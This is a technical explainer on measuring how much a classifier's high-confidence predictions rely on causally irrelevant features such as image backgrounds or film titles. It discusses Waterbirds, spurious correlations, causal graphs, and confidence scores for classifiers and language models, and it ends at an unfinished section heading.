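# Measuring how far a classifier's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features

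## What is measured, and why accuracy does not show it

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose internal numbers (parameters) come from training on examples with known labels. A feature is a property of the input, such as the shape of a bird's beak, the colour behind the bird, or a word in a sentence. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use "feature" in a different sense, for information encoded in a network's activations, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes.

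The quantity measured is how much a classifier's output changes, across its high-confidence predictions, when a feature that has no bearing on the correct label changes. For example, if someone photographs a duck on a lake and then the same duck on a forest path, the correct label is "duck" both times, but the classifier's output may change.

Confidence here has a technical meaning. For each class $k$ a neural network computes a number $z_k$, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

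$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest score, and that score is its confidence. With two classes and values of 3 and 0, for instance, the confidence is about 0.95. People usually read the confidence as a probability, but the formula does not guarantee that predictions made with 0.95 confidence are right 95% of the time. A classifier is calibrated if, at each confidence level, the fraction of its predictions that are right matches the confidence.

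### What training on average error rewards

Training usually follows a rule called empirical risk minimisation. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, define it as the choice of the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training examples:

$$\hat{f} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{f \in F} \; \frac{L(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

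where $F$ is the set of candidate classifiers, $\hat{f}$ is the one chosen, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the training inputs and their labels, and $L$ is the loss, a penalty for predictions that miss the correct label. No term in the formula concerns the reason why a prediction is right. Any feature that lowers the average loss is worth using, whether or not it has anything to do with the label.

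The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs, pasted them onto backgrounds from another, and labelled each bird a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) or a landbird (everything else). In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. This roughly mimics nature, where ducks mostly turn up on ponds, but the background of a pasted picture cannot alter the species of the bird. *ExMap* (2024) gives the size of each combination:

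| Bird | Background | Training images | Label guessed from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | Right |

The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, an association between an irrelevant feature and the label that holds in the data but may fail elsewhere. In statistics, the term means a correlation that is not causal. Machine-learning researchers use it more loosely, and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, distinguish four senses in the field's literature.

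A classifier could use this correlation and ignore the birds. If it answers "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background, it is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is also calibrated on these images if it reports a confidence of 0.85 for water backgrounds and 0.98 for land, because it is right on 1,057 of the 1,241 water images (85%) and 3,498 of the 3,554 land images (98%). A classifier can therefore be accurate, calibrated and confident while depending entirely on the background.

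Each row of the table is a group containing all the examples that share a label and a value of the irrelevant feature. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, which is zero for the background rule. Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds and got 97.3% average accuracy on new images, weighted to match the training proportions, and 60.0% in the worst group. When they added a strong penalty on large parameters, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. Average accuracy differs by 3.5 points across the three networks, while worst-group accuracy differs by more than 53. Average accuracy varies so much less because waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so getting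 every one of them wrong would lower it by only 1.2 points.

Newer and much larger models show the same gap. CLIP and SigLIP 2 are vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of captioned images. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each model's image encoder, using Waterbirds, and found worst-group accuracies of 61.6% and 67.4%. (Their averages, 79.8% and 83.6%, come from a test set with four equal groups and are not comparable with the 97.3% above.) When every bird in the training data had the matching background, worst-group accuracy fell to 24.5% and 21.9%. Their proposed pre-training method raised both above 90%, so the photographs contain enough information about the birds to classify them.

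A good score on a general benchmark also gives little warning of this kind of failure. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 vision-language models on ImageNet, a 1,000-class image collection, and on UrbanCars, where cars appear against misleading backgrounds and beside misleading objects. Two models with almost identical ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. The comparison does not isolate reliance on backgrounds, because the test sets are different, but it does show that someone choosing a model by its ImageNet score could miss a large difference in worst-group accuracy.

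### Two ways a classifier comes to use an irrelevant feature

Sometimes the irrelevant feature carries information that the rest of the input lacks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions whose output depended strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already thought were cancerous, perhaps because of facts that a photograph can't show. A classifier must use the ink to reach the lowest average error on such data. But the ink would be missing in a clinic that uses the classifier to help make the diagnosis, because doctors would not have drawn it yet.

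In other cases the relevant features would be enough, but the data do not favour them over the alternatives. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort the pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on new pictures made in the same way, so accuracy on an ordinary test set does not show which one the network uses. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing on pictures that broke the pattern. D'Amour and colleagues found that even the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run, can determine which shortcut a network learns, although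 accuracy on ordinary test data stays the same.

This distinction affects what users can learn from a measurement. Removing the dependence lowers accuracy on the original data when the ink carries extra information, but need not lower it with the stars and moons.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The background can matter in at least three senses: the correct label may depend on it (causal relevance), it may be correlated with the label (statistical relevance), or the classifier's output may depend on it (functional relevance). *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) formally defines each sense and shows that a feature can be relevant in one and irrelevant in another. The paper does not favor one definition, because the right choice depends on what one wants to find out.

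In Waterbirds, the label does not depend on the background, but the two are strongly correlated in the training set. We want to measure whether a particular classifier's output depends on the background, which cannot be determined from these facts about the data. If the photographs were rebalanced to remove the correlation, a network already trained on the old set would still respond to water exactly as before.

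To find out what a classifier's output depends on, one has to distinguish intervention from observation. Observation means recording the output on photographs that happen to have water in them, while intervention means setting the background to water, whatever the bird, and then recording the output. The two can give very different results. For example, an ideal classifier that uses only the bird and never errs would return "waterbird" for 85% of the training images with water and under 2% of those with land, which looks like heavy dependence on the background. Yet swapping the backgrounds would change none of its predictions, because the gap comes entirely from which backgrounds the waterbirds were placed on.

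Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider two binary features that always take the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a function that returns the first feature and ignores the second. Among cases where the second feature is 1, the average output is 1. If one instead sets the second feature to 1 and draws the first from its usual distribution, the average output is 1/2, the same as when one sets the second feature to 0. They also compute Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the inputs. The observational version gives the unused feature a credit of 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the case, and the interventional version gives it zero.

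It follows from their argument that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causes of things in the outside world. An experimenter can therefore change an input and watch the output without a theory of why ducks live on ponds. The experimenter needs such a theory, or at least a judgement, earlier, when deciding that the background is irrelevant to the label.

Worst-group accuracy is an observational measure. It compares different photographs of different birds, so a low figure can have causes other than the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy on a supposedly harder version of Waterbirds, and attributes this to three landbird species mislabeled as waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy also measures only whether predictions are correct, so it misses a background effect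 that lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.70 without changing the predicted class.

### Why confident predictions need their own measurement

The main reason to single out confident predictions is how people use classifiers. They often accept a prediction automatically if its confidence reaches some threshold and send the rest to a person for review. The reviewer may catch an uncertain prediction that depends on the background, but nobody checks the confident ones.

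If the background-only classifier described earlier is used with a threshold of 0.95, every image with a land background passes without review. Accuracy on these images is 98.4%, but they include all 56 waterbirds on land, which the classifier mislabels. The reviewer sees only the 1,241 images with water. The irrelevant feature has produced both the wrong labels and the high scores that let the errors pass without review. *BiPrompt* (2026) describes the same danger in vision-language models, where a strong cue such as a desert background can lead to confident but wrong predictions, and criticises methods that treat high confidence as a sign that a model has found the stable features.

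An average over all predictions would not isolate how far the confident ones depend on irrelevant features such as the background. Two classifiers can respond to the background equally strongly on average, even if one does so mainly on borderline images that a person will check anyway and the other mainly on images whose predictions are accepted without review.

### No standard metric, and four choices

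No single metric for this dependence is standard. Recent papers measure reliance on irrelevant features in ways that are not interchangeable:

- *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) averages a predictor's output over the values of the spurious feature while the relevant features stay fixed, and then takes the mean squared distance between the actual output and that average. If the spurious feature tells nothing further about the outcome in deployment, this is exactly the amount that reliance adds to the squared error.
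- *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text, starts from examples where a cue is present and the correct label contradicts it. It tests whether the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue more often there than in a control set without the cue.
- *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to mathematics problems and reports the relative fall in a language model's accuracy. A drop from 80% to 60% would count as 25%.

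A shift in confidence that never changed the predicted class would raise the squared-distance measure but leave the other two at zero. None of the three formulas is limited to confident predictions. "Confident reliance" here means reliance on irrelevant features averaged over confident predictions only. It is a working name, not an established term, because the quantity is put together from published parts.

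Anyone who wants to measure it has to make four choices, and a reported figure means little unless they come with it:

1. Which features count as irrelevant. The makers of Waterbirds settled this by construction. In most real data someone has to argue for it.
2. Which predictions count as confident. The usual device is a threshold on the confidence score, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer predictions to measure.
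3. How to change the irrelevant feature, or isolate it. One can paste in a new background, show the background with the bird removed, or, where editing is impossible, compare examples that already exist.
4. Which number sums up the result. It might be the average change in the score or the share of predictions that switch class, and the two can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

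## Deciding which features are causally irrelevant

A feature is causally irrelevant if someone could change it without changing the correct label. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, point out that a barometer predicts the weather very well, but nobody can improve the weather by moving the needle. The needle may still cause someone who looks at it to pack an umbrella. Similarly, if the correct label of a photograph is the species of the animal that stood in front of the camera, no edit to the photograph can change it, and even a bird's bill is irrelevant. The definition is therefore useful only if the correct label is the one a competent person would give to the edited picture. Where a laboratory test supplies the label, as with skin cancer, the expert has to imagine making the change to the patient. Surgical ink is irrelevant because wiping it off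 the skin would not alter the biopsy result.

Most people would say that in "Titanic was not good", a sentence from a negative film review, the film's title is irrelevant, while "not" and "good" matter. In a Waterbirds picture of a mallard in front of a lake, they would say that the lake is irrelevant and the duck's bill matters. However, published definitions of a spurious feature do not all agree.

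### Predicting the label and affecting the label

The broadest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in tasks meant to test language understanding, every correlation between the label and a single simple feature, such as the presence of one word, is spurious. With two labels, an ideal dataset would satisfy

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i$$

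Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing", which appears mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and would not choose a label from that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that a company can exploit the word if it only wants accurate sentiment predictions, but someone testing whether a machine understands language can't rely on it.

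Gardner and colleagues model how a word becomes correlated with a label as a process of rejection. A person draws an example from an unbiased source and, if it contains the word and has a negative label, discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the positive share is then $1/(2-r)$, which is 1/2 when $r$ is 0 and 2/3 when $r$ is 1/2. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 1/2, but it makes smaller deviations detectable. Suppose a word fails the test when its share deviates from 1/2 by more than five standard errors, which is roughly what a cautious test of 28,000 words at once requires. A word that occurs 100 times then fails if more than 75% of its examples share a label, and one that occurs 10,000 times fails if more than 52.5% do. When Gardner and colleagues ran their test on SNLI, a collection of sentence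 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, even "for", "to" and "near" failed.

Under this definition, "good" and "Titanic" in the film review are equally spurious if each predicts sentiment by itself. Gardner and colleagues intended the definition for language. It does not carry over to pictures, because the mallard's bill predicts "waterbird" without context, and a classifier should not ignore it.

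Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the definition groups together very different correlations, even in text. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict positive sentiment in "the pizza was amazing". But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

Eisenstein makes the point precise with a toy model in which every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase such as "was" or "was not", and an adjective phrase. Only the verb and adjective phrases affect the sentiment. A number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 sets how often writers pair pizza with praise and sushi with complaints, so that

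$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive, yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes the sentiment. Conversely, if half the positive sentences and half the negative ones contain a negation, neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, although adding "not" or replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it.

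Correlation with the label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to affect the label. A feature is causally irrelevant if changing it leaves the label the same, as with "pizza" in this model. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness meaningfully without domain knowledge, since nobody could tell from counts of words and labels that a sentence's subject does not affect its sentiment.

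### Necessity and sufficiency

"Not" has caused particular trouble, because researchers often list negation words among spurious features even though the label plainly depends on them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort out the confusion with two quantities from the theory of causation. Write $y$ for the label, $c$ for the rest of the text, and $Y_{\text{without}}$ and $Y_{\text{with}}$ for the labels that the text would have after someone replaced the feature or inserted it. The probability of necessity is

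$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{without}} \neq y \,\mid\, \text{feature present, label } y, \text{ context } c\big)$$

and the probability of sufficiency is

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{with}} = y \,\mid\, \text{feature absent, label other than } y, \text{ context } c\big)$$

To find PN, one takes a text that has both the feature and the label, replaces the feature with something else that fits, and asks how likely the label is to change. To find PS, one takes a text that has neither, inserts the feature, and asks how likely the label is to appear. Averaging over texts gives the feature a single PN and a single PS.

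"Titanic" has a PN and a PS of about zero. Replacing it with "Ip Man", the title of another film, leaves a negative review negative, and adding it to a positive review does not make that review negative. "Not" has a high PN in "Titanic was not good" because removing it turns the sentence into praise. Its PS is low because many positive reviews also contain the word ("I could not stop watching"). Joshi and colleagues call features like "Titanic" irrelevant and features like "not" necessary. The lake behind the mallard is irrelevant in the same sense.

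A feature counts as irrelevant only if it scores low on both probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS). In a review with ten sentences of praise, deleting "the movie is brilliant" leaves the review positive, so the sentence has a low PN. But adding it to a neutral review would probably make that review positive, so its PS is probably high.

Joshi and colleagues also define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, but they admit that this may be too strict, because context can modify the effect of almost any word. Under their definition, the word "not" is both spurious and relevant. The features used to test what a classifier's confident predictions depend on should therefore be chosen for their irrelevance rather than their spuriousness.

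A classifier makes an error if its output changes when "Titanic" is replaced with "Ip Man", or if its output stays the same when "not" is removed. Averaging the output changes over both features would mix errors with correct behaviour. Testing separately whether a classifier relies too heavily on "not" isn't easy either, because the tester has to keep the word and change its context, which introduces new features.

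Joshi and colleagues show the difficulty with another necessary feature, word overlap, in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and tested it on pairs in which the second sentence shares most of its words with the first but does not follow from it. It classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built around word overlap. The HANS pairs also require a grasp of grammar that MNLI pairs rarely require, so the lower figure does not measure reliance on overlap alone.

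The word "Titanic" can affect a review's sentiment. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", an example from Joshi and colleagues, replacing the title with the name of a notorious flop would turn praise into an insult. The causally irrelevant feature is therefore the title of the film under review, rather than every use of the word.

### How an irrelevant feature comes to predict the label

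If changing a feature does not affect the label, some other process must have produced the correlation between them. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) and *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) describe such processes with causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the table, $Y$ is the label, $Z$ the irrelevant feature, $U$ an unobserved cause, and $S$ the condition an example must meet to enter the dataset.

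| Origin of the correlation | Graph | Where to compare outputs across values of $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | $Z \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$ | Among all examples |
| Effect of the label | $Y \rightarrow Z$ | Among examples with the same label |
| Selection of the data | $Z \rightarrow S \leftarrow Y$ | Among examples with the same label |

Veitch and colleagues illustrate the common cause with product reviews. A classifier predicts from a review's text whether other shoppers will vote it helpful, and whether the review is positive should not matter. If book reviewers are more positive than clothing reviewers, and book buyers also vote reviews helpful more often, positive reviews will get more helpful votes even if shoppers do not care about tone.

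In Waterbirds, the background is an effect of the label because the dataset's makers chose each bird's background according to whether it was a waterbird. Surgical ink on skin lesions arises in a similar way.

To illustrate selection, Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will correlate with high scores in the dataset even if the two are unrelated among all films.

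Someone who can edit the input can measure the classifier's reliance on a feature without the causal graph, but the graph helps predict where the correlation between the feature and the label will fail. A correlation that comes from a common cause may change when a shop starts selling more clothes than books, and a correlation that comes from selection may disappear when someone collects the films by a different rule.

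The graph is essential when we can only compare existing examples and can't edit them, as the last column of the table indicates. The ideal Waterbirds classifier, which uses only the bird, appeared to depend heavily on the background when all images were compared. This apparent dependence disappears when only waterbirds are compared, because the classifier always returns "waterbird" on either background.

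Comparing examples with the same label can mislead when the feature and the label have a common cause. Suppose that half the reviews in a dataset are of books and are all positive, and the other half are of clothes and are all negative. Half the reviews in each group are detailed. Book buyers vote every review helpful, while clothes buyers vote only for the detailed ones. A classifier that uses only detail predicts "helpful" for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, so a comparison among all examples correctly finds no dependence on tone. Among the reviews that received helpful votes, the same classifier predicts "helpful" for half the positive ones and all the negative ones. This apparent strong dependence on tone is an artefact of comparing only reviews with the same label.

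The table leaves out two conditions. Its first row applies only when the input determines the label, as when shoppers read a review and then vote. If the label comes first, as when a critic's opinion produces the text, Veitch and colleagues prove that examples should be compared with others that have the same label, even when $Z$ and the label share a common cause. Eisenstein notes that text often fits both descriptions, since the writer had an opinion before writing and an annotator had to read the text to find it. When the input determines the label and the non-causal link between $Z$ and the label comes from selection, the proof also requires that the parts of the input unaffected by $Z$ would be enough to predict the label if that link were absent.

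In general, one cannot tell from the data which graph is right. Kaur and colleagues show that the type of graph can be identified under special conditions, for example when every irrelevant feature is recorded and all those correlated with the label have the same type of link to it. Otherwise a person has to specify the type. The choice affects accuracy in practice. They trained classifiers on coloured handwritten digits and tested them on data in which the relation between colour and label had changed. A training method that took the type of graph into account reached 70.4% accuracy, while four methods that did not use it reached between 29.4% and 50.0%.

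Even with the correct causal graph, a comparison of this kind can detect reliance on a feature but cannot rule it out. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that a classifier can satisfy the required independence and still respond to the feature, with no limit on how much.

In another possible causal graph, the feature is only partly irrelevant. Veitch and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which shoppers then find more helpful. Changing the words of praise while keeping the details does not affect helpfulness, but changing the reviewer's enthusiasm does, because the details change with it. Anyone who calls tone irrelevant therefore has to specify which change they mean. A counterfactual edit keeps everything that bears on the label, so it corresponds to changing only the words.

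### When the two parts share the same pixels

In the examples so far, we could name one part of the input that matters and another that does not. Chalupka and colleagues investigated whether that is always possible in an image. Their main example uses black-and-white pictures that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The target is some response to the picture, such as a person's behaviour. A horizontal bar makes the response more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on the response but still predicts it, because the hidden process that adds vertical bars also makes the response more likely by another route.

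They then group the pictures in two ways. Two pictures belong to the same predictive class if the response is equally likely when either one turns up, and to the same causal class if the response is equally likely when an experimenter puts either one in place. The four combinations of bars give four predictive classes but only two causal classes, with and without a horizontal bar. The paper's central result, the Causal Coarsening Theorem, is that in almost all cases each predictive class lies inside a single causal class. An experimenter can therefore find the causal classes by testing one picture from each predictive class. They call whatever distinguishes the predictive classes within a causal class the spurious correlate, which here is the vertical bar.

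Separating causal from spurious features can fail because both are functions of the same pixels. If the cause is the average brightness of an image and the spurious correlate is the presence of some shape, it may be impossible with any editing software to reach a given brightness without destroying the shape.

The second failure is more fundamental, because a single feature can be causal and spurious at once. Chalupka and colleagues consider an image that is either all white or all black, with a hidden variable that influences both the image and the response. In an example with invented numbers, a hidden coin makes the image white with probability 0.8 if it lands heads and 0.2 if it lands tails. The response has a probability of 0.2, plus 0.3 if the image is white, plus 0.4 if the coin landed heads. Someone who only observes sees the response after 82% of white images and 28% of black ones,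 a difference of 54 points. An experimenter who chooses the image sees it after 70% and 40%, a difference of 30 points. The other 24 points are spurious, but they belong to the same feature as the causal 30, so they can't be eliminated by removing a separate feature like the vertical bar.

Negation in language datasets is an example of a causally relevant feature that a classifier may overuse. Joshi and colleagues note that "not" affects whether two sentences contradict each other, and that the paid workers who wrote the examples also tended to produce contradictions by inserting a negation. A classifier trained on these examples may therefore give "not" more weight than its effect on the label justifies. Because the word is relevant, a measure confined to irrelevant features will miss this excess, so a classifier can score low on confident reliance while heavily overusing relevant features.

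### Other senses of "irrelevant" and "spurious"

Statistical tests of irrelevance need no causal graph and no experts, but Raskutti and colleagues show how they can go wrong. A feature is marginally irrelevant if it predicts nothing by itself, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds nothing once all the other features are known. If a label is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ, each coin is marginally irrelevant, yet turning either one over always changes the label. If two columns of a patient's record always contain the same number, each is conditionally irrelevant because it adds nothing to the other, but a classifier that averages the two columns depends on both. Using such a test to decide which features to examine could therefore leave out one that the classifier uses.

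Removing a feature and checking whether prediction gets worse is no more reliable, because the result depends on the type of model. In another of their examples, the label equals the square of one feature, and a second feature holds that square. The second feature adds no information, but a linear model needs it to predict the label accurately.

Raskutti and colleagues also state that if a feature's values are assigned at random, the feature is correlated with the outcome exactly when it affects the outcome. To test whether the background affects the label, a researcher can therefore paste birds onto random backgrounds, have people label the images, and see whether the labels vary with the background.

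Bell and Wang surveyed 200 machine-learning papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers who call a correlation spurious rarely discuss causes directly. Instead, these researchers object that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, does not generalise to new data, is not one a human would use, or does harm.

These complaints don't always coincide with causal irrelevance or with one another. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang observe that their correlation is stable and could be useful for prediction. Whether causal features usually generalise better is a separate question. A program that ranked job applicants exactly as a human recruiter does would be human-like but harmful, because it would reproduce the recruiter's prejudices.

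Even relevance to the task depends partly on the list of labels. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and Bell and Wang reproduce a photograph from that class of an angler holding up a tench. The angler counts as irrelevant because the labels include "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler".

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) defines spurious features partly by how the classifier uses them. Its dataset contains computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background, and in one training set 97% of the bulldogs appear in a jungle. Under the paper's definition, the jungle is spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of bulldogs, and harmful if it can trigger the prediction "bulldog" with no dog in the picture. This definition is reasonable for describing results, but it cannot supply the list of features to test. That list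 has to be ready before anyone looks at the classifier, and under this definition the same jungle would be spurious for one network and not for another.

### A procedure

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, needed a list of causally irrelevant features for models that predict which texts people prefer, such as which stories win upvotes. They checked three things about each candidate feature: whether it reflects something outside the text, such as the time of posting; whether it predicts preference through its correlation with something else, as when first-person writing goes with a popular genre; and whether a language model judges it to have no value. The first check is the easiest to defend. The second can discard a feature that also matters in its own right, and the third uses another model's judgement in place of experts'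 judgement.

A slower procedure, put together from the definitions above, keeps the human judgement in view:

1. **Name the feature and the change.** "Background" is too vague, but "everything outside the bird's outline, replaced with a photograph of a forest" can be tested. For text, "the title of the film under review, replaced with another title" excludes comparisons with *Titanic*. Automatic methods such as *UNMASK* can suggest candidates, but someone still has to judge them.

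2. **Draw the graph.** It should show how the feature came to predict the label, and whether the feature affects anything else that bears on the label, as enthusiasm affects detail. Any arrow that rests on a guess should be marked as one.

3. **Ask experts whether they would keep the label.** Chalupka and colleagues did something similar with handwritten digits that a program had altered, showing each one to five people and taking the majority answer. The share of labels that change when the feature is replaced estimates PN, and inserting the feature where it was absent gives an estimate of PS. If none of 50 edits changes the label, the true rate could still be about 6%, and it takes some 300 edits without a change to bring that limit down to 1%. Experts also contradict themselves, so they should label some unedited inputs twice for comparison. A duck that is harder to spot among reeds is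 still a duck, and the experts should know that difficulty is not the question.

4. **Record disagreement.** A majority vote makes three against two look the same as five against none. The individual answers should be kept, along with the reasons for them. Some experts may object that the edit looks fake or has damaged the bird, which calls for a better edit. Others may understand the task differently, as the angler and the makers of ImageNet would, and no edit will settle that.

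5. **Treat doubtful features as a separate class.** Features belong here if experts remain divided about them, if the graph contains a disputed arrow, or if nobody can change them without disturbing something relevant. Film genre is a likely member when the task is to predict star ratings, because Veitch and colleagues point out that using it may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application. The classifier's reliance on doubtful features is still worth measuring, but the figure should stand apart from the one for features that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Readers who would draw the line elsewhere can then see how much of the result depends on it.

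## Choosing which predictions count as confident

After listing the irrelevant features, evaluators choose which of the classifier's predictions to test. They need a confidence score to rank the predictions and a cut-off above which predictions count as confident. Both affect the result, because different scores can rank the same predictions differently, and changing the cut-off can greatly change the mix of inputs tested.

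### Scores for an ordinary classifier

The usual confidence score is the softmax probability of the predicted class. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that this score is the best possible if the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities, which the softmax formula does not guarantee.

A common alternative is the logit margin, the difference between the two largest softmax inputs $z_k$. The margin and the probability always rank predictions in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. For example, values of 3, 0 and 0 give a probability of 0.91 and a margin of 3, while values of 2.8, 0 and −5 give a higher probability, 0.94, and a smaller margin, 2.8. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that under the conditions that make the softmax probability optimal, the margin is optimal too, provided the classes below the top two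 have negligible probability. With two classes, a margin of 20 corresponds to a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so the margin can still rank the most confident predictions when the probability cannot.

Other scores measure how much an answer varies between networks. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting values. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by switching off a random subset of its units on each of several runs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a version that averages each class's probability over the runs and uses the largest average as the score. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead divides 1 by the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability over ten runs.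 If that probability is 0.6 on all ten runs, the first score is a middling 0.6 and the second is infinite.

An ensemble can also get a high confidence score when its networks disagree. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes a score that averages the confidences of the individual networks. If three networks each give a probability of 0.99 to a different class, this score is 0.99, but averaging the probabilities class by class would give each of the three classes about a third.

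Irrelevant features can lead networks to make conflicting predictions with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). In some training sets, the colour of the image nearly always matched the class. They tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the classes. The networks trained on coloured digits mostly gave conflicting answers, each with almost full confidence, while those trained without colour varied much more in their confidence and rarely disagreed completely.

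However, agreement is not evidence that the networks use the relevant features, because, as Wimmer and colleagues point out, all members of an ensemble may learn the same shortcut. When a single coloured pixel always matched the class, their networks began to agree again later in training.

The natural choice of confidence score is the one the deployed system uses to accept predictions without review. An ensemble's score measures the ensemble's confidence, so if the deployed system is a single network, that score can select different predictions from the ones the system would accept.

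### Scores for a language model

A language model that classifies by answering a question has two possible measures of confidence. The token score is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, and the stated confidence is the number it writes when asked how sure it is.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much the token score depends on the text before the answer. They took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and computed the probability of each answer in several contexts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. With a threshold of 0.7, at most about a fifth of the answers could count as confident after the bare question, and many more could after the original prompt.

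The token score also ranked the answers differently in the two contexts. AUROC, a standard measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757 between the two contexts. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked answers better than the token score in one context and worse in the other. A test that edits an irrelevant feature in a question should therefore keep the rest of the prompt fixed, because otherwise an effect of the wording could be mistaken for reliance on the feature.

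Stated confidence has other problems:

- It piles up at the top of the scale. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model asked for a number from 1 to 5 gave the maximum in 80% of the cases where it should have been uncertain.
- It can be far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports averages 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, although the size of the excess depends on the task.
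- The error can differ between groups. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a multiple-choice test in African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal.

Recalibrating with a rising curve from stated confidence to accuracy can reduce calibration error, but it can't rank a right answer above a wrong one that originally had a higher score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that this method reduced calibration errors from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032.

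### A fixed threshold or a fixed coverage

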